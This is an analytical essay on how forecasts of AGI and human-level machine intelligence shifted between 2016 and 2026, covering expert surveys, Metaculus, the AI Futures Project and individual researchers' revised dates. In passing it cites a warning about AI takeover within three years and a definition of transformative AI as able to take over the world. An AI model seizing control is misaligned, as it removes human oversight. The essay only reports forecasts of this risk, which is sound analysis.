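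Researchers who can't keep everything the same should try to change one thing at a time, as Walsh did when he put the 2012–13 definition to different experts. He regretted that Etzioni, who had wanted to test a similar idea, asked a different and simpler question about superintelligence. The question format also has to match, because in 2016 people gave later dates when asked for probabilities than when asked for years. If more than one thing has changed, anyone comparing the dates should estimate the effect of each change and show the calculation, even if the correction is as rough as the 23 years above.

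## How surveys and forecasting platforms moved after 2020

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions each time, so its results are the best record of how researchers' expectations have changed since the books came out. Over those eight years, the date by which they collectively gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance moved from 2061 to 2042. Forecasting platforms and smaller groups of specialists mostly changed their estimates sooner and by more, though some shifted back toward later dates during 2025.

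### Four rounds of the same survey

| Answers collected | HLMI, 50% date | Full automation of labour, 50% date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the wording barely changed between rounds. The 2024 figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article that the Hungarian business news site Portfolio published shortly after AI Impacts released the results in September 2026. Portfolio gives the 2022 round's date as 2059, which AI Impacts also published originally, but later changes to AI Impacts' code and data cleaning moved it to 2060.

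The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023. The 2022 survey took place in the summer, a few months before ChatGPT was released. By the next survey, researchers had also seen GPT-4, several competing chatbots and two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI. Language models are the obvious explanation for the jump, but the survey can't show how much of it came from the systems and how much from the publicity.

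The shorter timelines in the 2023 survey probably weren't caused by a change of respondents. The survey covered six publication venues instead of two and had about four times as many participants, but according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, this had no notable effect on opinion. The format of the questions still mattered a great deal. People who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while people who named probabilities put it 34 years away. Both figures were below the 37 years in the combined forecast of 2022. Where respondents had studied mattered less than in 2016. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia now expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, whereas in 2016 the gap between Asia and North America was 44 years.

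Forecasts for particular abilities changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys asked about 32 of the same tasks, such as folding laundry, and the 50% dates for these moved only one year earlier on average. Eleven moved later. Most of the tasks were already forecast to be less than ten years away, so their dates could not have moved thirteen years earlier. Still, if researchers had worked out their HLMI dates from the abilities that machines lacked, the forecasts for some tasks should have changed more. The thirteen-year change in HLMI dates looks more like a revised general impression of how fast the field was moving.

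The 10% date for HLMI was 2025 in the 2016 survey, 2029 in the 2022 survey and 2027 in the 2023 survey. Between 2016 and 2023, the 10% date moved two years later while the 50% date moved much earlier, shrinking the gap between them from 36 years to 20. A minority of researchers had always given early forecasts, which kept the 10% date early, and by 2023 more of their colleagues were thinking in terms of a few decades.

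In the 2024 round, the team emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, about half that of 2016. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people who had been invited by mistake. The team thinks the survey underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it samples. People at these companies see new systems first and may expect HLMI sooner, so 2042 could be later than the estimate from a survey of the whole field. The answers were 21 months old when they were published.

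### Full automation of labour and the reanalysis

Taken alone, answers to the question about occupations suggested in 2022 that timelines were getting longer. The 50% date for full automation of labour moved from 2138 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022, then fell to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. The 2024 date was still 56 years later than the date for HLMI.

Grace and her colleagues still don't know why the two dates are so far apart. The 2023 paper notes one difference between the questions besides the one between tasks and occupations. Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the others may have allowed for wars or other disasters. That probably doesn't explain a gap of more than half a century. When the 2023 survey asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often named a computing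 or mathematical job. Many AI researchers apparently thought that work like their own would be automated last, although several forecasters now expect AI to take over programming first.

If the two questions describe nearly the same event, there is little reason to report one answer more prominently than the other. Adamczewski's reanalysis pooled the answers, and AI Impacts presented the new charts on its blog in December 2024 and released the code. The pooled forecast from the 2023 survey gives a 20% chance that machines will be able to do everything by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

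The original headline estimate was a 50% chance by 2047, but the pooled forecast is 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. A straight line between those two points reaches 50% in about 2075, though the real curve may reach it some years earlier or later.

Pooling the questions can't explain the whole change. By 2048 the original forecast for HLMI is at about 51%. The forecast for full automation of labour gives 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, so by 2048 it should be at roughly

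10% + 40% × (2048 − 2037) / (2116 − 2037) ≈ 16%

The average of 51% and 16% is about 33%, or 40% when weighted by the number of people who answered each question (1,714 and 774). Both are well above 20%, so the reanalysis must also have combined individual answers differently, probably in a way that gave less influence to people with very short timelines.

The pooled forecast also puts much more probability on late arrival than Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 poll, in which the median date for a 90% chance was 2075. Bostrom complained at the time that the poll's medians put too little probability on late dates, and on this point the 2023 respondents as a group were closer to him than to the people he had polled.

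### Metaculus

Forecasters on Metaculus can change their predictions at any time, whereas AI Impacts' survey respondents answer once. Metaculus medians therefore move within days of a new result. The forecasters are self-selected, and many take part because they are interested in AI.

When Metaculus opened its question about the "first general AI" in August 2020, the median forecast was around the middle of the century. It dropped to roughly 2040 in 2022 and to about 2031 by the end of 2024. The median for "weakly general" AI fell most in the spring of 2022, from around 2040 to about 2028. Google had just announced PaLM, a language model that could explain jokes, and DeepMind had announced Gato, a single network that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. AI Impacts surveyed researchers a few months later and found their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) almost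 unchanged since 2016. Metaculus users had reacted about a year before the researchers did, though the criteria for "weakly general" AI are much easier to meet than those for HLMI.

Both Metaculus medians moved later by roughly a year or two during 2025 and the first half of 2026. In the latest available copy of the platform's question list, from 26 July 2026, the median is August 2028 for weakly general AI (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the first general AI (about 1,900). The median date for weakly general AI was almost the same in the spring of 2022, when it was six years away.

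A median forecast can move later even if nobody becomes more sceptical. Suppose that at the start of 2025 a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2030 and 80% by the end of 2040. If 2026 ends without AGI and she has learned nothing else, she must spread all her probability over the remaining years. Her new median is the date at which her old forecast reached 60%, because half of the 80% she had placed after 2026 falls before it. If her old forecast rose in a straight line between 2030 and 2040, that date is early in 2034, more than three years later than her old median.

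HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, quotes Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report. He said that many people had pushed their timelines back over the previous year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was, and that an AI would need many more practical skills to cope with the complexity of the real world.

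The rules of the "weakly general" question may also add some delay. One of its four tests is a type of Turing test based on a contest that no longer takes place. AI companies also have little reason to run all four tests on a single system, so the August 2028 date is partly a forecast of when someone will do so.

### Cotra's update and the 2022 tournament

In her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it might take to train a transformative AI. She used several comparisons with biology, including the amount of computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood. She then projected when someone would be able to afford that much computation. Her median estimate was about 2050.

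In August 2022, Ajeya Cotra moved her median estimate for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, and raised her probability for 2036 from roughly 15% to 35%. She cited continued progress from larger neural networks and no clear sign that the approach was failing. She also thought that a model might not need as much computing power for training on long tasks. Part of the ten-year shift came from a change in definition. She now pictured a somewhat lower bar, an AI that could automate AI research, because such a system might soon produce the other capabilities.

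Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, gave much later dates that summer. The Forecasting Research Institute brought 89 of them together with 80 experts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded participants for persuasive arguments as well as for forecasts. It ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT came out. For one question, Nick Bostrom was named as the judge of whether AGI existed, which avoided the problem of defining it. The median superforecaster thought there was a 1% chance that he would say AGI existed by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. A straight line between the last two puts the 50% date in about 2077.

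### The 2026 expert panel

Four years later, the same institute asked its standing panel of experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public, when they expected AGI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both years are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the panel gave a median probability of 80%.

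The forecast is later without the condition that AGI arrives this century. If there is an 80% chance of AGI this century, and half of that chance falls before the end of 2050, the overall probability by then is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%), which happens after 2050. The result is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions.

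If superforecasters also thought that AGI was about 80% likely this century, their overall probability for 2047 would be around 40%. The tournament's superforecasters had given about half that for 2050. Opinion clearly enough moved toward earlier AGI, but it is difficult to say exactly how far, because the 2026 question also used a hard standard for AGI, whereas the earlier one depended on Bostrom's judgement.

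The panel's forecasts for nearer events help explain why its AGI date is still so late. The institute asked about the longest software tasks that an AI can complete with 80% success, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This figure, tracked by the evaluation group METR, was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and gave it a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters put the eight-hour date at 2028, and the public put it at 2037.

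Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. Reaching eight hours takes another 1.2 doublings, which at the same pace would happen in the autumn of 2027. The experts' forecast of 2030 therefore makes sense only if they expected progress to slow sharply or allowed for a long delay before anyone measured it. The AI Futures Project, using the same METR data, estimated a doubling time of four to four and a half months, which would mean eight hours by early 2027 from the April starting point. METR added a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 8 May, near the end of the survey, so anyone who had already answered was working from older data.

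The experts also disagree widely, which the medians don't show. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a 2025 survey in which the same panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous mathematical problems) by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at only 30%.

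### Groups that expect AGI sooner

In the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, the median 50% date for AGI was 2033. The mean was 2034, so the group had no long tail of very late estimates like the one that put the mean of the 2012–13 poll four decades after the median. The survey is good evidence of what people planning AI safety work believe, but not of what AI researchers in general believe.

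In a small October 2026 poll of published AI researchers, an even larger share thought AGI was near. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that of the 103 researchers the news site Cybernews questioned, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% thought it could appear within two years and 19.4% expected it to take three to five, so the median answer was three to five years. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is a far lower bar than HLMI.

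Yet 52.4% of the same group said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. At least some of them must have expected that breakthrough very soon, because 66% of the sample thought AGI already existed or was at most five years away. Russell and Brooks had both cited missing ideas as a reason to expect AGI to take many decades.

### The AI Futures Project's changing forecasts

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has documented its changes of mind more closely than any other forecaster. Its dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. The project forecasts several milestones, and its best-known date hasn't always been for the same one.

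| Forecast made | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | May 2031 (published model), late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (Eli Lifland, previously about 2030) |

The scenario *AI 2027* set an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, earlier than lead author Kokotajlo's median forecast at publication. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), his median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The team kept 2027 because it was still his modal year, the single year he thought most likely. A mode usually falls earlier than a median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

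In late 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had. Newspapers reported that the group had given up on 2027. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that the newspapers had compared an old mode with a new median, exaggerating the change. The objection is fair, but a shift of three to five years between models is still large for a forecast whose target was only a few years away.

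Isshiki (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, a column in the Japanese technology press, attributed the later dates to shortages of electricity, data centres and chips, but the project itself attributed a significant part of the change to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated. That estimate is very important in such models because faster research brings the next improvement forward, and the gains compound.

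The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder about a year and a half earlier, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The reasons included METR's revised measurements of task length and results from new models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the dates only slightly earlier, though the team felt more confident in its model.

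The biggest change came in November, after METR reported on the pace of progress inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In an update quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland says that his median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Everyone on the team now thought this milestone would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, which is a less safe assumption now that governments and companies are discussing how to do so.

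Mowshowitz thought the update went in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also asked why it had taken METR to persuade people of what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. If the news mostly confirmed those statements, the update should have been smaller.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, used other companies' data to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messier. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could handle with 80% success in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly than either the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend implied.

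The two findings don't necessarily conflict. METR's report was about Anthropic, and Naam used almost no data from Anthropic because the company had not released enough detail. AI could also double research speed by doing many short jobs well, even if it couldn't manage a long project alone. But a superhuman AI researcher would have to do both. If OpenAI's figures are typical, 2027 looks too early, unless the acceleration METR found soon produces systems that are much better at long projects.

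### Beside the dates in the books

The 2042 date from the latest AI Impacts survey, which researchers answered in December 2024, is only two years later than the date from Bostrom's poll in *Superintelligence* (2014). It is about twenty years earlier than the dates in *2062* and *The Precipice*.

But the 2012–13 poll defined HLMI much less strictly. Under that definition, the 2024 respondents would presumably have given a date before 2042, perhaps well before. The earlier poll's 2040 date also came from AGI enthusiasts, while the latest survey polled people who publish at mainstream venues. Mainstream researchers now expect a stricter version of HLMI by about the date that enthusiasts gave for the weaker version in 2012.

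The median guess in Ford's *Architects of Intelligence*, 2093, looks late by comparison, at 51 years after the latest HLMI date. The exception is the question about occupations, whose latest 50% date, 2098, is five years after Ford's median. Anyone who thinks that wording produces more careful answers could say that his interviewees' views are still fairly ordinary.

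## How the researchers and authors changed their own dates

A survey's median can move just because different people replied. A revised date from the same person avoids that problem and usually comes with a reason. Of the people Ford interviewed in 2018, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have most openly admitted to changing their minds. Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks have stuck to their forecasts. Yann LeCun's date is now decades earlier, though he still thinks today's methods are missing something essential.

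### Hinton

In 2018 Hinton told Ford it would take 10 to 100 years before a machine, or a group of machines, could hold a two-hour conversation as well as a person. In spring 2023 he left Google and gave a shorter timeline for a more ambitious milestone, AI outsmarting humans. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that he had once thought this might take up to 50 years, and now tentatively expected it to take 5 to 20.

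The "up to" is slightly wrong, because in Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, Hinton recalls having thought it was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". Both versions are recollections, and what he told Ford was vaguer and about a narrower ability.

He had believed for years that neural networks were inferior to brains, and changed his mind after seeing how far they had come in five years. He advised taking the difference between the old and new systems and projecting it forwards. He also told MIT Technology Review that the largest language models had at most about a trillion connections, compared with roughly 100 trillion in a brain, yet held far more knowledge than any one person. He suggested that they might have a better learning algorithm than people do. The comparison suggests that the models store knowledge very efficiently, but it is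 weaker evidence that they learn better, because a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs.

Hinton has updated his range several times since:

| Statement | Years ahead | Calendar years | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10 to 100 | 2028–2118 | A two-hour conversation as good as a person's |
| 2023 | 5 to 20 | 2028–2043 | AI smarter than people |
| April 2025 | 4 to 19 | 2029–2044 | Superintelligence |
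| November 2026 | 3 to 10 | 2029–2036 | AI smarter than people |

The early end of Hinton's range has barely moved in eight years. Nearly all the change is at the late end, where he first stopped allowing for a wait of most of a century and then, much more recently, for a wait into the 2040s.

The dates in Hinton's April 2025 range were one year later than those he gave two years earlier, though PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* calls the new range a significant acceleration. Hinton did tell CBS in the April 2025 interview that AI had developed "even faster than I thought", and he singled out agents, which can act in the world instead of just answering questions. But faster progress than expected should have made the dates earlier. He probably doesn't choose the ends of his ranges precisely enough for a shift of a year or two to be meaningful.

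At a conference in New York in May 2026, Hinton said he expected AI to overtake the world's best mathematicians within a decade but to take longer to match Einstein, perhaps up to 20 years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*).

AlphaGo first learned by copying expert moves, then became far stronger by playing against itself and generating its own training data. A program can do something similar in mathematics by inventing conjectures, testing them and learning from its failures. Hinton thinks language models can do this with ordinary beliefs too. A model reasons from some of its beliefs to a new conclusion. If the conclusion contradicts another of its beliefs, at least one of the beliefs or steps must be wrong, and the model can learn from the conflict without new data. Hinton said Demis Hassabis agreed with him that models could get much smarter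 this way.

The argument is limited because a contradiction doesn't show which belief is false. A proof checker can resolve this in mathematics, but in other fields a model could make all its beliefs consistent and still be wrong about the world. The argument therefore supports Hinton's date for mathematicians better than it supports a date for AI that is generally smarter than people.

By November he was giving a range of three to ten years, shown in the table's last row, on the American television programme *Firing Line*. The Hindi daily Amar Ujala (2026) reports him saying that AI was getting smarter faster than expected and would soon write its own code to improve itself. Amar Ujala's headline mentions only the three years.

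The same week, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano also warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes Christiano and Hinton as delivering the warning together, but the only statement about timing it attributes to Hinton is that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed.

Hinton's forecasts sound a little more extreme than they are because he defines superintelligence less strictly than Bostrom does. He told the Guardian in October 2026 that it simply means "smarter than people", according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. But being smarter than people is still a much higher bar than conversing as well as they do, so Hinton has moved further since 2018 than is apparent from his ranges alone.

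### Bengio and Hassabis

Bengio told Ford it was useless to guess a date. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and many other leading researchers used to think human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it might be only years or decades away. His written estimate that summer was 5 to 20 years, the same as Hinton's.

Bengio said the giant leap made by systems like ChatGPT had surprised him, because it was becoming hard to tell whether one was talking to a person or a machine. This was a good reason to reconsider, since in 2018 he had doubted that a computer could learn what words mean just by reading huge amounts of text, and ChatGPT had learned mostly that way. Whether it understands words is still disputed, but it uses them much better than his earlier view suggested it would. In a 2025 TED talk he also cited METR's finding that the length of task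 AI can complete was doubling about every seven months.

Hassabis may have changed his date less than his public statements suggest. He told Ford in 2018 that the remaining milestones were all a long way off. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he gave a 50% chance that AGI, meaning a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, would arrive by the end of the decade. But he has also said that when he and Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, they expected the project to take about 20 years, and that it was on track. If so, his private date in 2018 was also around 2030, and by "a long way off" he meant about twelve years.

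There is good evidence that Legg's estimate stayed the same, because he wrote on his blog at the end of 2011 that he was leaving his estimate for human-level AI unchanged, with a mean of 2028. The evidence for Hassabis is mainly his own later account, which isn't conclusive because founders of successful companies tend to remember having had a plan. Still, it seems likely that Hassabis has changed what he is willing to say in public more than what he expects.

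### Kurzweil and Brooks

Kurzweil first gave 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999 and repeated it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024. He still bases the date on exponential growth in the computing that a dollar buys. He told the Guardian in June 2024 that he had stayed consistent, but he weakened his definition slightly by adding that AI might need a few more years after 2029 to surpass the best people at some skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays.

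Other forecasters have moved so far towards Kurzweil that 2029 no longer sounds eccentric. But his consistency isn't in itself evidence that the date is right. Over 25 years, someone who weighs new evidence should usually move a date a little, sometimes earlier and sometimes later. Since Kurzweil hasn't moved his, either events have gone almost exactly as he expected or he gives new evidence very little weight.

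Brooks's record is more detailed. On 1 January 2018 he published on his blog a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, space travel, robotics and AI, and promised to review it every New Year's Day until 2050. The most recent review appeared in January 2026. He predicts that some events won't happen before a given year and that others will happen by a given year. He marks the most distant events as "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

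The list has no date for AGI, but two entries roughly indicate his view. He gave 2048 for a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog, and "not in my lifetime" for one that understands its own existence, or other people, the way a six-year-old does. Both are consistent with the AGI date of 2200 he gave Ford that year.

Brooks doesn't let himself change the original dates. This makes the list a fair test of his predictions but a poor guide to what he thinks now, because an unchanged 2048 could mean that he still believes it or only that he is following his own rule. The comments he adds each year are more informative. In recent editions they are still sceptical about language models and humanoid robots, so his views probably haven't changed much.

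### LeCun and Marcus

LeCun, often described as the sceptic among the pioneers of deep learning, hasn't changed his mind about what AI is missing. He thinks language models lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, and the ability to reason and plan. In 2018 he told Ford that machines had to learn how the world works by watching it, and he later left Meta to found a company that works on this problem.

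LeCun's date has changed a lot. He told Ford that AGI might take 50 or 100 years, which means 2068 to 2118. In a talk in October 2024, he said it would take years, "if not a decade", to get everything in his proposed design for human-level AI working. A decade from that talk is 2034, at least 34 years earlier than the dates he gave Ford. The two statements aren't quite about the same thing, since a design can work without reaching human level, and he had warned Ford that new obstacles would turn up after the first one. Even so, LeCun now disagrees with Hassabis much more about the method than about the year.

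Gary Marcus told IEEE Spectrum in 2017 that it would take 20 to 50 years, or until sometime between 2037 and 2067, for machines to be able to read and reason about new situations. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not exist by the end of 2029. The bet is consistent with his earlier range, but it would also be consistent with an estimate of 2032, so it doesn't show whether he changed his estimate.

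Marcus gave no date in his reply to Hinton's talk in 2026. According to Lichtenberg, he wrote that language models are "interactive fiction" trained to predict what real beings say, not beings themselves. He thinks they mostly memorise the internet, whereas a person builds a picture of the world through experience. Much of this argument is about whether the models have an inner life, and models without one could still learn to do most people's jobs. Only the claim about memorising bears on timelines, because a system that mostly memorises should do badly in unfamiliar situations.

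### The book authors

Bostrom said in 2025 that nobody could rule out superintelligence arriving within a year or two. In 2014 he had thought there was more than a 10% chance that even human-level machine intelligence would not exist by 2100. A person with very broad uncertainty could believe both, because the first statement is about the early end of the range and the second is about the late end. The 2025 remark probably means that he gives early dates more weight than he used to, but it doesn't show how much more.

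Ord gave the most complete recent forecast. In July 2026 he told Wiblin that he saw a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2038. He thought it could well arrive before the end of the current US presidential term but probably wouldn't, and he couldn't quite rule out that it already existed in secret. His 80% range runs from about three years, or 2029, to more than a century.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of AGI within a century at about one in two. By 2026, his 50% date had moved from around 2120 to 2038. The later estimate also sets a higher bar, because he defines transformative AI as AI that is able to take over the world and is already doubling the pace of science. Some of the 82-year change may reflect a disagreement he already had with experts, since he relied on their opinion in 2020 and gave his own in 2026. He still has reasons to expect delay. Each year's new books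 and papers add little to the text that companies have already used for training. If larger systems haven't produced extremely powerful AI by the mid-2030s, he thinks that may be a sign that the field needs new ideas, which could take a very long time.

Russell has not replaced his "eighty years" with an equally specific estimate. In 2022 he still accepted John McCarthy's range of five to 500 years. He later told Time that general-purpose AI now seemed much more likely to arrive before anyone knew how to make it safe. That implies a shorter timeline, though he could also have become more pessimistic about the pace of safety research.

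Tegmark gave only other people's dates in *Life 3.0*. In October 2025, his institute's statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence similarly cited leading companies' aim to build it in the coming decade. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the statement, but signing didn't commit them to the companies' schedule.

Walsh's date of 2062 was the median answer in his survey, so newer surveys are the best way to update it. Between 2016 and 2024, the date by which the AI Impacts surveys gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 19 years earlier. The same shift would move Walsh's date to 2043. Walsh has not made this forecast himself, and it is only a rough guide to how his experts might answer today, because his definition of HLMI was less demanding.

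### The changes side by side

| Person | Early statement | Later statement | Size of change | Reason given | Did the event change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10 to 100 years (2018) | 3 to 10 years (2026) | Late end 82 years earlier, early end almost the same | Faster progress than expected | Yes, now harder |
| Bengio | Refused to guess (2018) | 5 to 20 years (2023) | Can't be calculated | Surprise at ChatGPT | Not clearly defined in 2018 |
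| Hassabis | "A long way off" (2018) | 50% by 2030 (2026) | Possibly none | Says the original plan is on track | Not clearly defined in 2018 |
| Kurzweil | 2029 (2018) | 2029 (2024) | None | Exponential growth in computing | Slightly, now easier |
| Brooks | 2200 (2018) | Original list of predictions kept (2026) | None visible | Language models have narrow abilities | Yes, the list has no date for AGI |
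| LeCun | 50 to 100 years (2018) | Years, "if not a decade" (2024) | At least 34 years earlier | A new design that learns how the world works | Somewhat |
| Marcus | 20 to 50 years (2017) | Not by the end of 2029 (2022) | None visible | Language models lack real understanding | Yes, now broader |
| Bostrom | Over 10% chance of none by 2100 (2014) | A year or two can't be ruled out (2025) | Can't be calculated | Recent progress | Yes, now harder |
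| Ord | About 50% within a century (2020) | 50% by 2038 (2026) | 82 years earlier | Now gives his own estimate | Yes, now harder |
| Russell | "Say eighty years" (2019) | No new year | Can't be calculated | Recent advances | Yes, now general-purpose AI |

### What a public change of mind is worth

The revisions are most convincing when someone names an earlier belief and explains what proved it wrong. Hinton and Bengio both did this, though it was somewhat embarrassing to admit they had misjudged how quickly the technology they had spent their careers on would improve. Bengio's case is particularly convincing because his earlier doubt about learning from text is in print, so readers can check it without relying on his memory.

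Hinton and Bengio both arrived at a range of 5 to 20 years, but they have worked in the same field for decades and reacted to the same few language models within months of each other. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasts would be.

Many of these people also have something to gain from their dates. Hassabis runs an AI laboratory, which can attract money and staff more easily if AGI seems close. LeCun's company depends on language models not being enough to reach AGI. Brooks and Marcus co-founded a robotics company, Robust.AI, in 2019, and Marcus has a large audience for his criticism of the leading laboratories.

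Hinton said he left Google so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without it reflecting on the company, and he has campaigned on AI safety ever since. The University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026) announced a $700,000 gift from the Good Ventures foundation to support that work. The money came almost three years after he shortened his timeline, so it can't explain why he did. But a campaigner has a reason to emphasise the early end of a range. When the Guardian asked about his estimates of the risk of extinction, Hinton said that the point of giving numbers was to convey that the risk is serious. If he chooses his dates for the same reason, they are more like warnings than careful estimates.

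The people in the table aren't a representative sample either. Journalists are much more likely to report that a famous scientist has changed his mind than that a less famous one hasn't, and nobody can follow up the 16 anonymous guesses in Ford's list. Even if three of the nine people who gave 2098 or later now said 2036, the median of the 18 guesses would fall from 2093 to 2068, which is still 26 years later than the date from AI Impacts' latest survey.

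## Predictions that have already come due

It is too early to judge Walsh's estimate of 2062 or Russell's of eighty years. But the researchers who answered the 2016 survey also estimated dates for 32 smaller achievements, from winning at poker to writing a bestseller, and many of those dates have passed. Some of the authors and interviewees also made predictions about Go, driverless cars and conversation, which are easier to check than a date for AGI.

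### Two gradings of the 2016 list

Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), compared each task's median 50% date with the year AI first managed it, as best he could tell. By his count, AI managed six tasks earlier than the median researcher expected and six later, so the panel was neither optimistic nor pessimistic overall. Two dates were exactly right: 2019 for playing poker well enough to win the World Series, and 2023 for writing a good high-school history essay. The only really surprising miss was Angry Birds, since the researchers had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players by 2023, and it hadn't.

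The dates in his table are slightly less flattering. Eight tasks were late, if every miss counts. AI completed three of them within a year after the median date, and the other five were still overdue when he wrote.

Levermore (2023) had graded the same list a few months earlier and agreed with Alexander on every task except the history essay, which he didn't think AI could do yet. By his count, AI had managed ten of the 32 tasks, and the panel's probabilities implied about nine. He also calculated the panel's Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The panel scored 0.21. It would have scored 0.27 if all its dates had been 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if they had been 1.5 times closer.

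The panel was therefore about right on the overall pace, but much worse at predicting which tasks AI would achieve. A forecaster who knew nothing about AI and gave every task the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.22. Levermore thinks his method scored the panel a little too harshly because it rounded many probabilities down. When he shuffled the panel's dates among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers knew something about which tasks were easier, though he tried only one shuffle. Text and programming had moved faster than they expected and games and robotics more slowly, and these errors roughly cancelled out in the total.

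### What the 2022 panel got wrong

In summer 2022 AI Impacts asked 740 researchers about the same 32 tasks. Only 45 of them had also answered in 2016, and this panel did much worse. Alexander found that AI had achieved nine of the tasks before the panel's median dates and none on time or late. The researchers had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of being achieved so soon.

AI had already done some of the tasks. A program called Pluribus had beaten leading poker professionals in 2019, but the panel expected AI to reach that standard in 2027. The panel gave 2025 for sorting unfamiliar images into groups and for writing simple Python programs, but Alexander dated both achievements to 2021.

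Respondents may have assumed that a survey about the future wouldn't ask about the past. Alexander tested this explanation with five tasks that AI first managed when OpenAI released ChatGPT, about three months after the survey closed. That assumption couldn't have affected the answers for these tasks, yet the panel's median estimates for them ranged from four to ten years. Across the whole list, the order in which the researchers expected AI to manage the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match.

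The grading may explain part of the failure. Whether an AI gives "good answers" to questions with no definite answer is a matter of opinion, and a researcher who saw such systems fail every day could fairly have said "not yet". The poker date is harder to excuse, because all three judges who helped with the grading agreed that Pluribus had met the milestone.

### A distance that sounds reasonable

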